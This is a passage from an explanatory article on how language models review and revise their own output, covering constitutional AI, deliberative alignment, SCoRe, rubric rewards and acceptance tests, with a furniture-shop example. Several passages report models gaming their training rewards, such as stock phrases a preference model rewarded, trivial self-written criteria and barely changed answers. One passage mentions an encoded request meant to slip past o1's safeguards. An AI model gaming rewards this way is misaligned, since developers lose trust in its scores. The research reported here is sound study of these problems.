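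Critiques may still be needed for detailed rules, despite these results. The instruction to make an answer less harmful already indicates roughly what to change, but a model instructed to make the desk email comply must still work out that the email is 11 words too long.

Too much training in the second stage also made some models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests. The preference model had presumably rewarded such phrases.

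### What happened in a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. The model wrote about 11,000 revised answers for the first stage. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers, so part of the feedback came from a stronger model.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

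The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite closing lines over and over. Zhang traced this to the model's own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. After training on them, the model repeated whole sentences as well. Zhang suggests cleaning the revisions before training and having a stronger model check them.

Zhang calls this "model collapse", which usually means a decline over several generations of training on model output. Gambetta et al. (2024) trained Llama 2 7B this way in *Learning by Surprise* and found that collapse was worse when the model had written 75% of each training document than when it had written 25%. Zhang's model went through the process only once, so its problem is better described as copying a fault in the training data.

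### Training in a misreading

The same process could entrench a misreading of a rule. Suppose the furniture shop trains a model on 1,000 of the model's own revised emails. Eighty of them answer customers who bought a stock item in a chosen colour and should get a refund. The model sometimes assumes that an item in a chosen colour was made to order, so 60 of the 80 drafts offer a repair instead.

If the model makes this mistake consistently during review, it approves those 60 drafts and changes the 20 correct ones, so all 80 revised emails offer a repair. Before training, the model got 75% of these cases wrong. Afterwards it will probably get nearly all of them wrong and approve them on review. The occasional correct drafts that might have alerted someone to the problem will be gone.

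Average compliance could still rise if review also fixes most of the banned phrases and overlong emails in the other 920 cases, even though one group of customers would be treated worse. Keeping only emails that the model approves wouldn't help, because it approves the misread ones. The shop would need someone to check a sample against the order records before training, or to rewrite rule 4 to say what counts as made to order.

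### Teaching the rules themselves

Constitutional AI uses the principles to produce training examples but does not include them in those examples, so the trained model has to infer them. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the written rules and reason about them before answering. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the process has four steps:

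1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, and the model reasons about them and answers. A reward model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts but keep the reasoning that refers to them, then train the model on the result. The model learns both what the rules say and how to apply them.
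4. They use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, with the same reward model judging the answers.

In one example, a user sent OpenAI's o1 an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police could not trace, and told it not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its hidden reasoning, recalled the policy on illegal behaviour and refused. It made this check before answering, as Align3 does, but the policy came from its training instead of the prompt.

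OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards and at answering harmless requests that look suspicious. But o1 was also a stronger reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that OpenAI has since used the method on other models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

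This method can make it harder for a business to change its rules. If the furniture shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, it can edit a prompt in a minute, but a model that has memorised the old rule may need retraining. And if the reward model consistently misapplies a rule, training will teach the model the same mistake.

### Training a model to correct itself

Deliberative alignment improves the first answer, but doesn't specifically train a model to revise one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to teach that skill in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Training Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of its own successful corrections in mathematics did not work well, but they then developed a more effective method called SCoRe.

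The table shows accuracy on 500 problems before and after one revision. The last two columns are calculated from the share of problems whose result changed.

| Training | First answer | After revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| None, with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| Successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
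| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

A model trained only on successful corrections had no training examples of answers that should be left alone, and it still changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples reduced these errors but also made the model less likely to correct anything. In another version of the training, the model stopped changing its answers altogether.

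Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. First, the examples contain mistakes the model made before training. The trained model makes different mistakes, and it was worse at fixing those. Second, a model can score just as well in training by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it, without learning to correct itself.

SCoRe deals with the first problem by having the model practise on fresh answers of its own throughout training. To deal with the second, it starts with a stage that rewards only the revised answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes first answers. The model therefore can't raise its score just by answering better the first time. The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

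reward for the revision = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores before and after the revision, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right one earns 1, failing to correct a wrong one earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 2.

Revision improved mostly because the model damaged fewer correct answers. The repair rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the damage rate fell from 30% to 2%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, SCoRe training increased Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain from revision to 12.2 points, up from 3.0.

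The net benefit is smaller than the change in these rates suggests. In mathematics, SCoRe's revised answers scored only 2.6 points higher than the first answers of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers (61.8%). The researchers also trained and tested only one round of revision, so the figures don't show whether further rounds would help.

SCoRe needs an answer key during training, but not when the trained model is used. For the furniture shop, a program could replace the key for rules 1 to 3, but a model would have to judge the tone, and its errors would affect the reward.

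### A critic trained for written constraints

Finding violations is often the harder part of review, so another option is to train a separate critic. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check an answer against every constraint in an instruction. A companion model first turns the instruction into a checklist. The critic then gives an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each item in one pass.

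The training data came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote five critiques of each answer. The researchers filtered these in several ways:

- Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and matched its verdict, which removed 11.3% of the critiques.
- For constraints on length, a program counted the words or characters, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique accordingly.
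- A verdict survived only if at least 75% of the critiques agreed on it.
- Of the explanations that supported the verdict, the researchers kept the one most similar to the rest.

After learning from these examples, the critic trained on pairs of critiques that differed only where one had a wrong verdict, which focused the training on mistakes. The table gives F1 for broken constraints, the measure used earlier for critics. Every model checked the full list of constraints in one pass.

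| Test | IF-Critic | Gemini 3 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| CFBench | 79 | 81 | 76 |
| TRACE | 74 | 66 | 64 |
| Multi-IF | 84 | 89 | 90 |

The small critic had a slightly higher overall average than the larger models, but its advantage did not hold on every test. It did best on EvalCritic, which the researchers built, and on TRACE. It scored lower than both larger models on Multi-IF, the only test where a program supplied the correct verdicts. Counting was a weak point throughout development. Removing the program that measured length lowered the critic's scores more than removing any other filtering step.

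The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using IF-Critic to set each answer's reward equal to its item compliance. The model's full compliance on CFBench, as marked by GPT-4o, rose from 46% to 59%. With QwQ-32B, a larger general model, as the judge during training, full compliance reached 54% and training took about three times as long. On Multi-IF, which is checked by a program, the first-turn score rose from 76.1% to 81.9% with IF-Critic and to 78.6% with QwQ-32B.

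IF-Critic shows that a fairly small model can learn to find violations about as well as much larger ones if its training examples are clean. Without any filtering of those examples, its average score on Multi-IF fell from 90 to 78. This isn't strictly self-critique, because IF-Critic learned from another model's critiques and judges other models' answers.

### Checklists and self-written criteria as rewards

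IF-Critic is one case of a wider practice, in which developers use a list of criteria, often called a rubric, as the reward in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. With equal weights that add up to 1, this is item compliance, the reward used with IF-Critic. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that such checklists worked significantly better as rewards than a judge's single overall rating.

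*Autorubric* (2026) applied the method to instruction following. The developers trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 requests with expert-written criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers. On 81 other requests, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter. The average score during training peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

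Developers can reduce the judge's errors by giving it less to decide. When a program can check a criterion, the judging model in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) only extracts the relevant value from the answer, and the program does the scoring. For the shop's fifth rule, a model could pick out any date in the email, and a program could look for it in the order record.

A model can write the criteria for its own reward. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposed criteria for good reasoning and was rewarded only for meeting them, not for correct answers. Its reasoning improved steadily. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, its reasoning did not improve and at one point suddenly got worse, so the model's criteria contained useful information.

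*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar result. A model rewarded for meeting its own criteria averaged 57.2 across three measures, compared with 54.0 for one trained in the usual way with reference criteria. The first model also wrote out its criteria before answering, which the second seems not to have done, and that may have helped by itself.

The paper warns that the model may write a few trivial criteria that any answer would meet. To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for the format of the criteria. A fixed specification such as the shop's avoids the problem because the model can't drop the refund rule from the list. But the model can still earn the full reward for a wrong offer if the judge interprets "made-to-order" the same way.

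## How should a review loop be built and tested?

A reliable loop relies as little as possible on the model's judgment of its own work. Programs check every rule they can, the model edits only the passages that fail, and a revision replaces the old version only if it passes the checks. Testing the loop requires a fair comparison, because several published gains come from comparisons that favoured the loop.

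### Splitting the rules and choosing a checker

Reviewers find more violations when they check one rule at a time, as the DeCRIM study showed with GPT-4-Turbo. A numbered rule can still contain several requirements, so the list may need further splitting. This is one way to do it for the furniture shop:

| Rule | Separate checks | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | Is the word count 120 or less? | Program |
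| 2. Banned phrase | Is the phrase absent? | Program |
| 3. Closing sentence | Does the last sentence match exactly? | Program |
| 4. Refund or repair | What does the email offer? | Model |
| | Does the order record call for that offer? | Program |
| 5. No invented dates | Which delivery or repair dates does the email mention? | Model |
| | Is each of them in the order record? | Program |
| 6. Tone | Is the email friendly? Does it blame the customer? | Model, one question at a time |

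A program checks rule 4 by reading the order record, so a customer's remark about choosing a colour can't affect the verdict on whether a desk was made to order.

Anyone building a review loop should test a model on each kind of violation before relying on it as a checker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, with a method they call UCoE. They take an ordinary answer, break one property of it, and see whether a candidate reviewer scores the original higher than the broken version. They then keep the candidate with the highest score on its weakest kind of fault, because a reviewer with a good average can still miss one kind. This worked only slightly better than picking a reviewer at random. In one test, a judge preferred the final answers to unreviewed ones 58.3% of the time, compared with 56.7%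 for a random choice.

### Critics with tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, presented a single framework for several kinds of task in which a model consults outside tools before it criticises its answer. Earlier work had already used outside knowledge to revise models' output. The tools were a search engine for factual questions, a Python interpreter for programs that solve mathematics problems, and an online service that scores text for toxicity. These are the results for ChatGPT as it was in early 2023:

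| Task | First answer | Critique without the tool | Critique with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| School mathematics, accuracy | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Mathematics with tables, accuracy | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

The tool made a large difference for facts and toxicity but added little in mathematics, where ChatGPT could correct many programs by rereading them. The interpreter mattered more for text-davinci-003, an older model. Review without the interpreter lowered that model's accuracy in school mathematics from 70.1% to 68.3%, while review with it raised accuracy to 72.2%.

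The toxicity result probably overstates the benefit because the same service supplied both the feedback and the final score. A text could pass by exploiting the service's mistakes.

### Turning rules with exceptions into logic programs

Programs can also check some conditional rules. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had models translate problems into answer set programming, a logic language designed for rules with exceptions. The shop's refund rule could look like this:

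```
offer(refund) :- reported_within_30_days, not made_to_order.
offer(repair) :- reported_within_30_days, made_to_order.
```

The word "not" means the program has no grounds to conclude the item was made to order, so the default is a refund. A single fact showing that it was made to order changes the refund to a repair.

Ishay and Lee tested a loop in which a model writes a program and a solver runs it. The model then reads the solver's output and replies either UPDATE, with a new version of the program, or PASS. The test problems were grid puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning problems and questions about default rules. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with about two revisions per problem.

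| Model | Accuracy without revision | Accuracy with revision | Approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% |

The false approvals in the last column occur because the model issues the final verdict. The solver can detect a program that fails to run, but not one that misstates the problem. On the puzzles and Sudokus, revision cut the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18, while the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127. If a model wrongly entered the desk as made to order, the solver would return "repair" without reporting an error.

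Revision could also hurt when the first attempt was already good. On one set of questions about default rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% without revision and 93.8% with it.

The choice of logic matters too. When Ishay and Lee used a logic without a built-in way to express "unless", the same loop scored about 35% on two sets of questions about default rules, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With answer set programming, it scored 93% and 84%.

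They also varied the length of the language guide in the prompt. On the puzzles and planning problems, accuracy was 73.1% with a 2,600-token guide, 70.0% with a 22,000-token guide, and 61.4% with no guide. Programs left out more of the problem's constraints with the long guide than with none. This is a reason to keep the explanations that go with a specification short.

The furniture shop has an advantage over these tests because its refund rule stays the same from one email to the next. It could have a model translate the rule into a program once, check the program by hand against past orders, and then use it for every email.

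### Editing only the passage that fails

Some rules still need a model to judge compliance. That model should work in a fresh context with the rules, the order record and the draft, since models tend to judge work more leniently when it is in their own conversation.

The revision should change as little text as possible, whoever finds the violation, because a full rewrite can break rules that the draft obeyed. *MemMend* (2026) compares local edits with full rewrites on 886 questions. Local edits scored 0.8 points higher on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, but the effect on a judge's scores was unclear. The evidence is stronger where facts must stay the same. In *PatchWrite* (2026), both approaches repaired the fault in a manuscript, but readers preferred the locally edited version in all 16 pairs.

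Checking that important items are still present catches only some of the damage from rewriting. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano did to documents over repeated edits, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the rest was content the model had changed incorrectly, which is harder to detect automatically.

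### Rechecking every rule

A local edit can break a rule elsewhere, so the loop has to rerun every check on the complete new version. Suppose an email with a word limit has 114 words, and two corrections each add four. Either correction alone keeps the email within the limit, but together they push it over, to 122 words.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, built a loop in which a program makes every decision. The task was to produce English reading passages at one of five levels of difficulty. The program averages four standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a text suits, and compares the result with the target range. The loop works as follows:

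1. If the passage is outside the range, the program asks the model to replace words, change sentence structures, or both.
2. It measures how many of the source's names, numbers and keywords the edited passage still contains.
3. It keeps the edit only if enough of them remain and the passage has reached the range or moved closer to its middle.
4. It stops when the passage is in the range, or after five rounds.

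A single prompt reached the right difficulty in 21.1% to 31.6% of cases, depending on the model, while the loop reached it in 92.5% to 98.8% and needed fewer than two rounds on average. GPT-5-mini, one of the two models included in both tests, improved from 31.6% with a single prompt to 92.5% with the loop.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the loop edits each passage until it meets the same measure used to judge success. The result shows that a program can move a model's output towards a target number, but not that readers find the passages easier or harder. This objection doesn't apply to a rule that is itself a number, such as a word limit.

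Their content check is weaker than it may appear. The score is

0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

where each term is a share between 0 and 1, and the usual minimum is 0.72. A passage that kept all its names and keywords but only one of its five numbers would score 0.45 + 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.72 and pass. The check also accepts "decreased by 20 percent" in place of "increased by 20 percent", since the number is still there. For an order number or a refund amount, the shop would need a rule that the exact value must survive.

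### The arithmetic of an acceptance test

A loop with an acceptance test keeps the old version unless the new one passes. The effect is easiest to see if the test judges each change to a rule separately. Let u be the share of repairs that the test lets through and v the share of damage. The repair rate becomes ua, the damage rate becomes vb, and the limit becomes

limit = ua / (ua + vb)

In the earlier example, a = 0.30 and b = 0.03. If the test lets through 90% of repairs and 10% of damage, a falls to 0.27 and b to 0.003, and the limit rises from 0.91 to 0.99. The table shows the effect on drafts that follow 95% of their rules, assuming ten rules per answer and independent failures.

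| | Item compliance, no test | Full compliance, no test | Item compliance, with test | Full compliance, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 95.0% | 59.9% | 95.0% | 59.9% |
| After round 1 | 93.7% | 51.9% | 96.1% | 66.9% |
| After round 2 | 92.7% | 47.1% | 96.8% | 72.5% |
| After round 3 | 92.1% | 44.1% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Limit | 90.9% | 38.6% | 98.9% | 89.5% |

With the same reviewer and reviser, the loop makes these drafts worse without the test and better with it. The limit depends only on the ratio of u to v, so a test that blocks half of the repairs and half of the damage slows the loop without changing the limit.

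Real revisions fix some violations and introduce others, but the test usually has to accept or reject the whole text. The bookcase revision fixed two violations and introduced one in its closing sentence. A test that rejects any new violation would have lost both fixes, while counting the rules obeyed would have led to accepting the revision with its faulty closing sentence.

The strict test is practical for short specifications. If a draft obeys seven of ten rules, the chance that a round damages none of them is 0.97^7, or 81%. The repair rate then falls from 0.30 to about 0.24, and the damage rate falls to zero. If the draft obeys 95 of 100 rules, the chance is only 0.97^95, or about 6%, so the test would reject nearly every revision. Local edits make the strict test practical for long specifications because each edit puts fewer rules at risk and the loop can accept or reject it separately.

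### How well acceptance tests work

If programs can check all the rules, v is zero. A model's verdicts are less certain. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, measured how often models accept good repairs. They made a small edit to each of 85 drafts that broke a rule, such as one requiring a certain word. A program confirmed that each edit fixed the violation and broke no other checked rule.

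The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, and other models in fresh sessions rejected 20.4%, which puts u at roughly 0.80 to 0.85. The difference was within the margin of error, so there was no sign that models reject a specific correction more often when the draft is their own. The test used four mid-range models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

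Some rejections may have been reasonable. In 38 of 39 cases, the author objected to a flaw in the edit. One objection was that a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check. Acceptance also depended on how the edits were presented. In an early trial, the models saw several similar edits for each draft and accepted only about 44%, often rejecting an edit because another had already fixed the problem. In the next trial, which offered one edit at a time, they accepted 84%.

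Guey and Bougault's first trial produced no harmful edits, which is encouraging for small edits but meant they could not estimate v, the more important number. With u = 0.80, the limit in the example above would be 0.99 if v were 0.10 and 0.94 if v were 0.50.

UCoE provides some evidence on harmful revisions. It makes one local repair and accepts it only if a separate model, using explicit criteria, scores the new version higher by a set margin. Of 360 revisions of answers to difficult user requests, it accepted 94. An outside judge found 73 of these better than the draft, 7 worse and 14 equal. The judge assessed only the accepted revisions, so these results don't show how many good ones UCoE rejected.

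A review loop with a poor acceptance test can produce worse answers than no loop. Xu and colleagues allowed four other methods one revision each, and each method used its own model-based score to decide whether to accept it. Across six benchmarks, the judge preferred their answers to unreviewed ones only 45% to 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference. On conversations with instructions spread over several turns, the figure for the smaller model was 31% to 39%. These methods also carried notes from one task to the next, which may have caused part of the loss. On IFBench, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, UCoE raised accuracy from 30.0% to 34.7%, and a general model judge raised it to 33.3%.

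### A medical test and a bug

In *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), a fixed model that detects forged medical scans examines its errors and proposes lasting changes to its notes and image-analysis tools, rather than revising text. A change takes effect only if it causes no net loss on up to 40 recent scans and loses at most one correct answer on 100 others. Chen and Feng credit this acceptance test with a gain of 17.5 points, compared with at most 6.5 for any way of improving reflection.

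A programming error made the test approve every change in one run, which ended at 69.5% accuracy. With a working test, the same set-up reached 87.0%, but two repeats with different training scans reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs with a working test scored 5 to 17.5 points higher than the faulty run, or about 10 on average, but there was only one faulty run to compare with.

The 6.5-point figure is also misleading as a measure of reflection because it came from calibrating the tools' readings against scans with known answers. The best change to reflection itself, combining three separate analyses of the errors, added 4.0 points in a single run.

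In one round, seven changes each passed the test individually but together made the system accept far more forgeries, and it didn't recover in the remaining ten rounds. The faulty test went unnoticed for a day because the main scores came from different code and looked normal. A text-revision loop should regularly run its checks on answers with known violations to confirm that those answers still fail.

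### When to stop

The simplest safe rule is to stop the loop when every check passes, when the text starts to repeat, or after a fixed number of rounds. Gou and colleagues stopped revising when an answer stayed the same through two corrections in a row, and found that two or three rounds brought most of the benefit.

Repeated drafts are a good warning sign that further revision will fail. Jiang and colleagues studied texts that still missed an exact length or a required phrase after four revisions. The odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower if every revision so far had repeated an earlier draft than if none had, after adjusting for factors such as the remaining error. Removing earlier drafts from the prompt does not reliably prevent repetition. On other kinds of rule, it made a new draft up to 36 percentage points more likely for some models and up to 61 points less likely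 for others.

A loop also needs a plan for answers that never pass. In the reading-passage test, 1.2% to 7.5% of passages were still outside the range after five rounds. If an email still fails after the last round, the furniture shop could send it to an employee with a list of the failed checks.

### Comparing the loop with fair alternatives

To find out whether its loop is worth using, the shop could run these versions on the same few hundred customer messages:

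| Version | What a comparison with the full loop shows |
|---|---|
| One answer, with all the rules in the first prompt | Whether the loop beats a good prompt |
| Several separate answers at the same total cost, with the same checks choosing one | Whether revising beats trying again |
| The loop without its acceptance test | What the acceptance test adds |

The first prompt deserves as much care as the loop. In the reading-passage test, single prompts missed the target difficulty in a consistent pattern, with texts too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three. Zhou and colleagues had already corrected a similar bias in length by asking for more words than they wanted, but they didn't try this for difficulty. Their baseline also wrote passages from scratch, while the loop adapted existing ones. The loop's advantage is too large for these differences to explain easily,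 but its exact size is uncertain.

A fair test gives the review loop and its alternatives the same number of tokens, because a loop can use many times as many as a single answer. When programs can check the answers, a strong alternative is to generate several separately and keep one that passes. If each email has a 60% chance of obeying every rule and the attempts are independent, four attempts include at least one compliant email 97% of the time. In practice, the figure will be lower because difficult messages will cause repeated failures.

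Gou and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on factual questions. Revision with search results beat the best of several new answers by 4.5 points with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 points with ChatGPT. Both methods used the correct answers, revision to decide what to revise and sampling to pick the best attempt, so the result doesn't show which would do better in ordinary use.

### Choosing the judge and counting the changes

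The final judge should have no part in the loop. For rules that need judgement, the best judges are people who don't know which version they are reading. If a model has to judge instead, it should compare each pair of answers in both orders, as in the UCoE tests, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

A reviewer and a final judge can be less independent than they seem. In UCoE, they were different models, but both belonged to the Qwen family. For the larger of the two writing models, the developers also used answers from the model that later served as judge to define a good answer, so the reviewer's criteria may have matched the judge's. This can't explain the whole gain, because the smaller model improved slightly more without the use of the judge's answers.

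The results should count repairs and damage separately for each rule, both before and after the acceptance test. These counts give a, b, u and v, and show which part of the loop needs work. A low u means the test rejects too many good revisions, while a high v means it misses damage.

Damage is rare in a good loop, so measuring it takes a lot of data. Even if no damage is found among 300 obeyed rules, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the loop would damage roughly one in ten fully compliant answers if each had ten rules.

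Tests also need repeated runs. The medical system that once reached 87.0% averaged 79.3% over its three runs, no better than the unchanged model's 79.5%. Tests should score the version that the loop would deliver, because a user without the right answers can't know which round was best. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports that gains from picking the best round disappeared under this standard in a task about locating objects in images.

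### Checking that the answer is still useful

An answer can obey every rule and still be useless. If a customer asks whether the shop sells oak bookcases, an email containing only the closing sentence from rule 3 breaks none of the six rules. A loop that optimises for compliance may drift towards such answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule.

The shop could show employees unlabeled drafts and revisions and ask which they would rather send. It could also track how often customers have to write again about the same problem. If compliance rises while employees prefer the drafts, the specification is probably missing something, such as a rule that the email must answer the customer's question.
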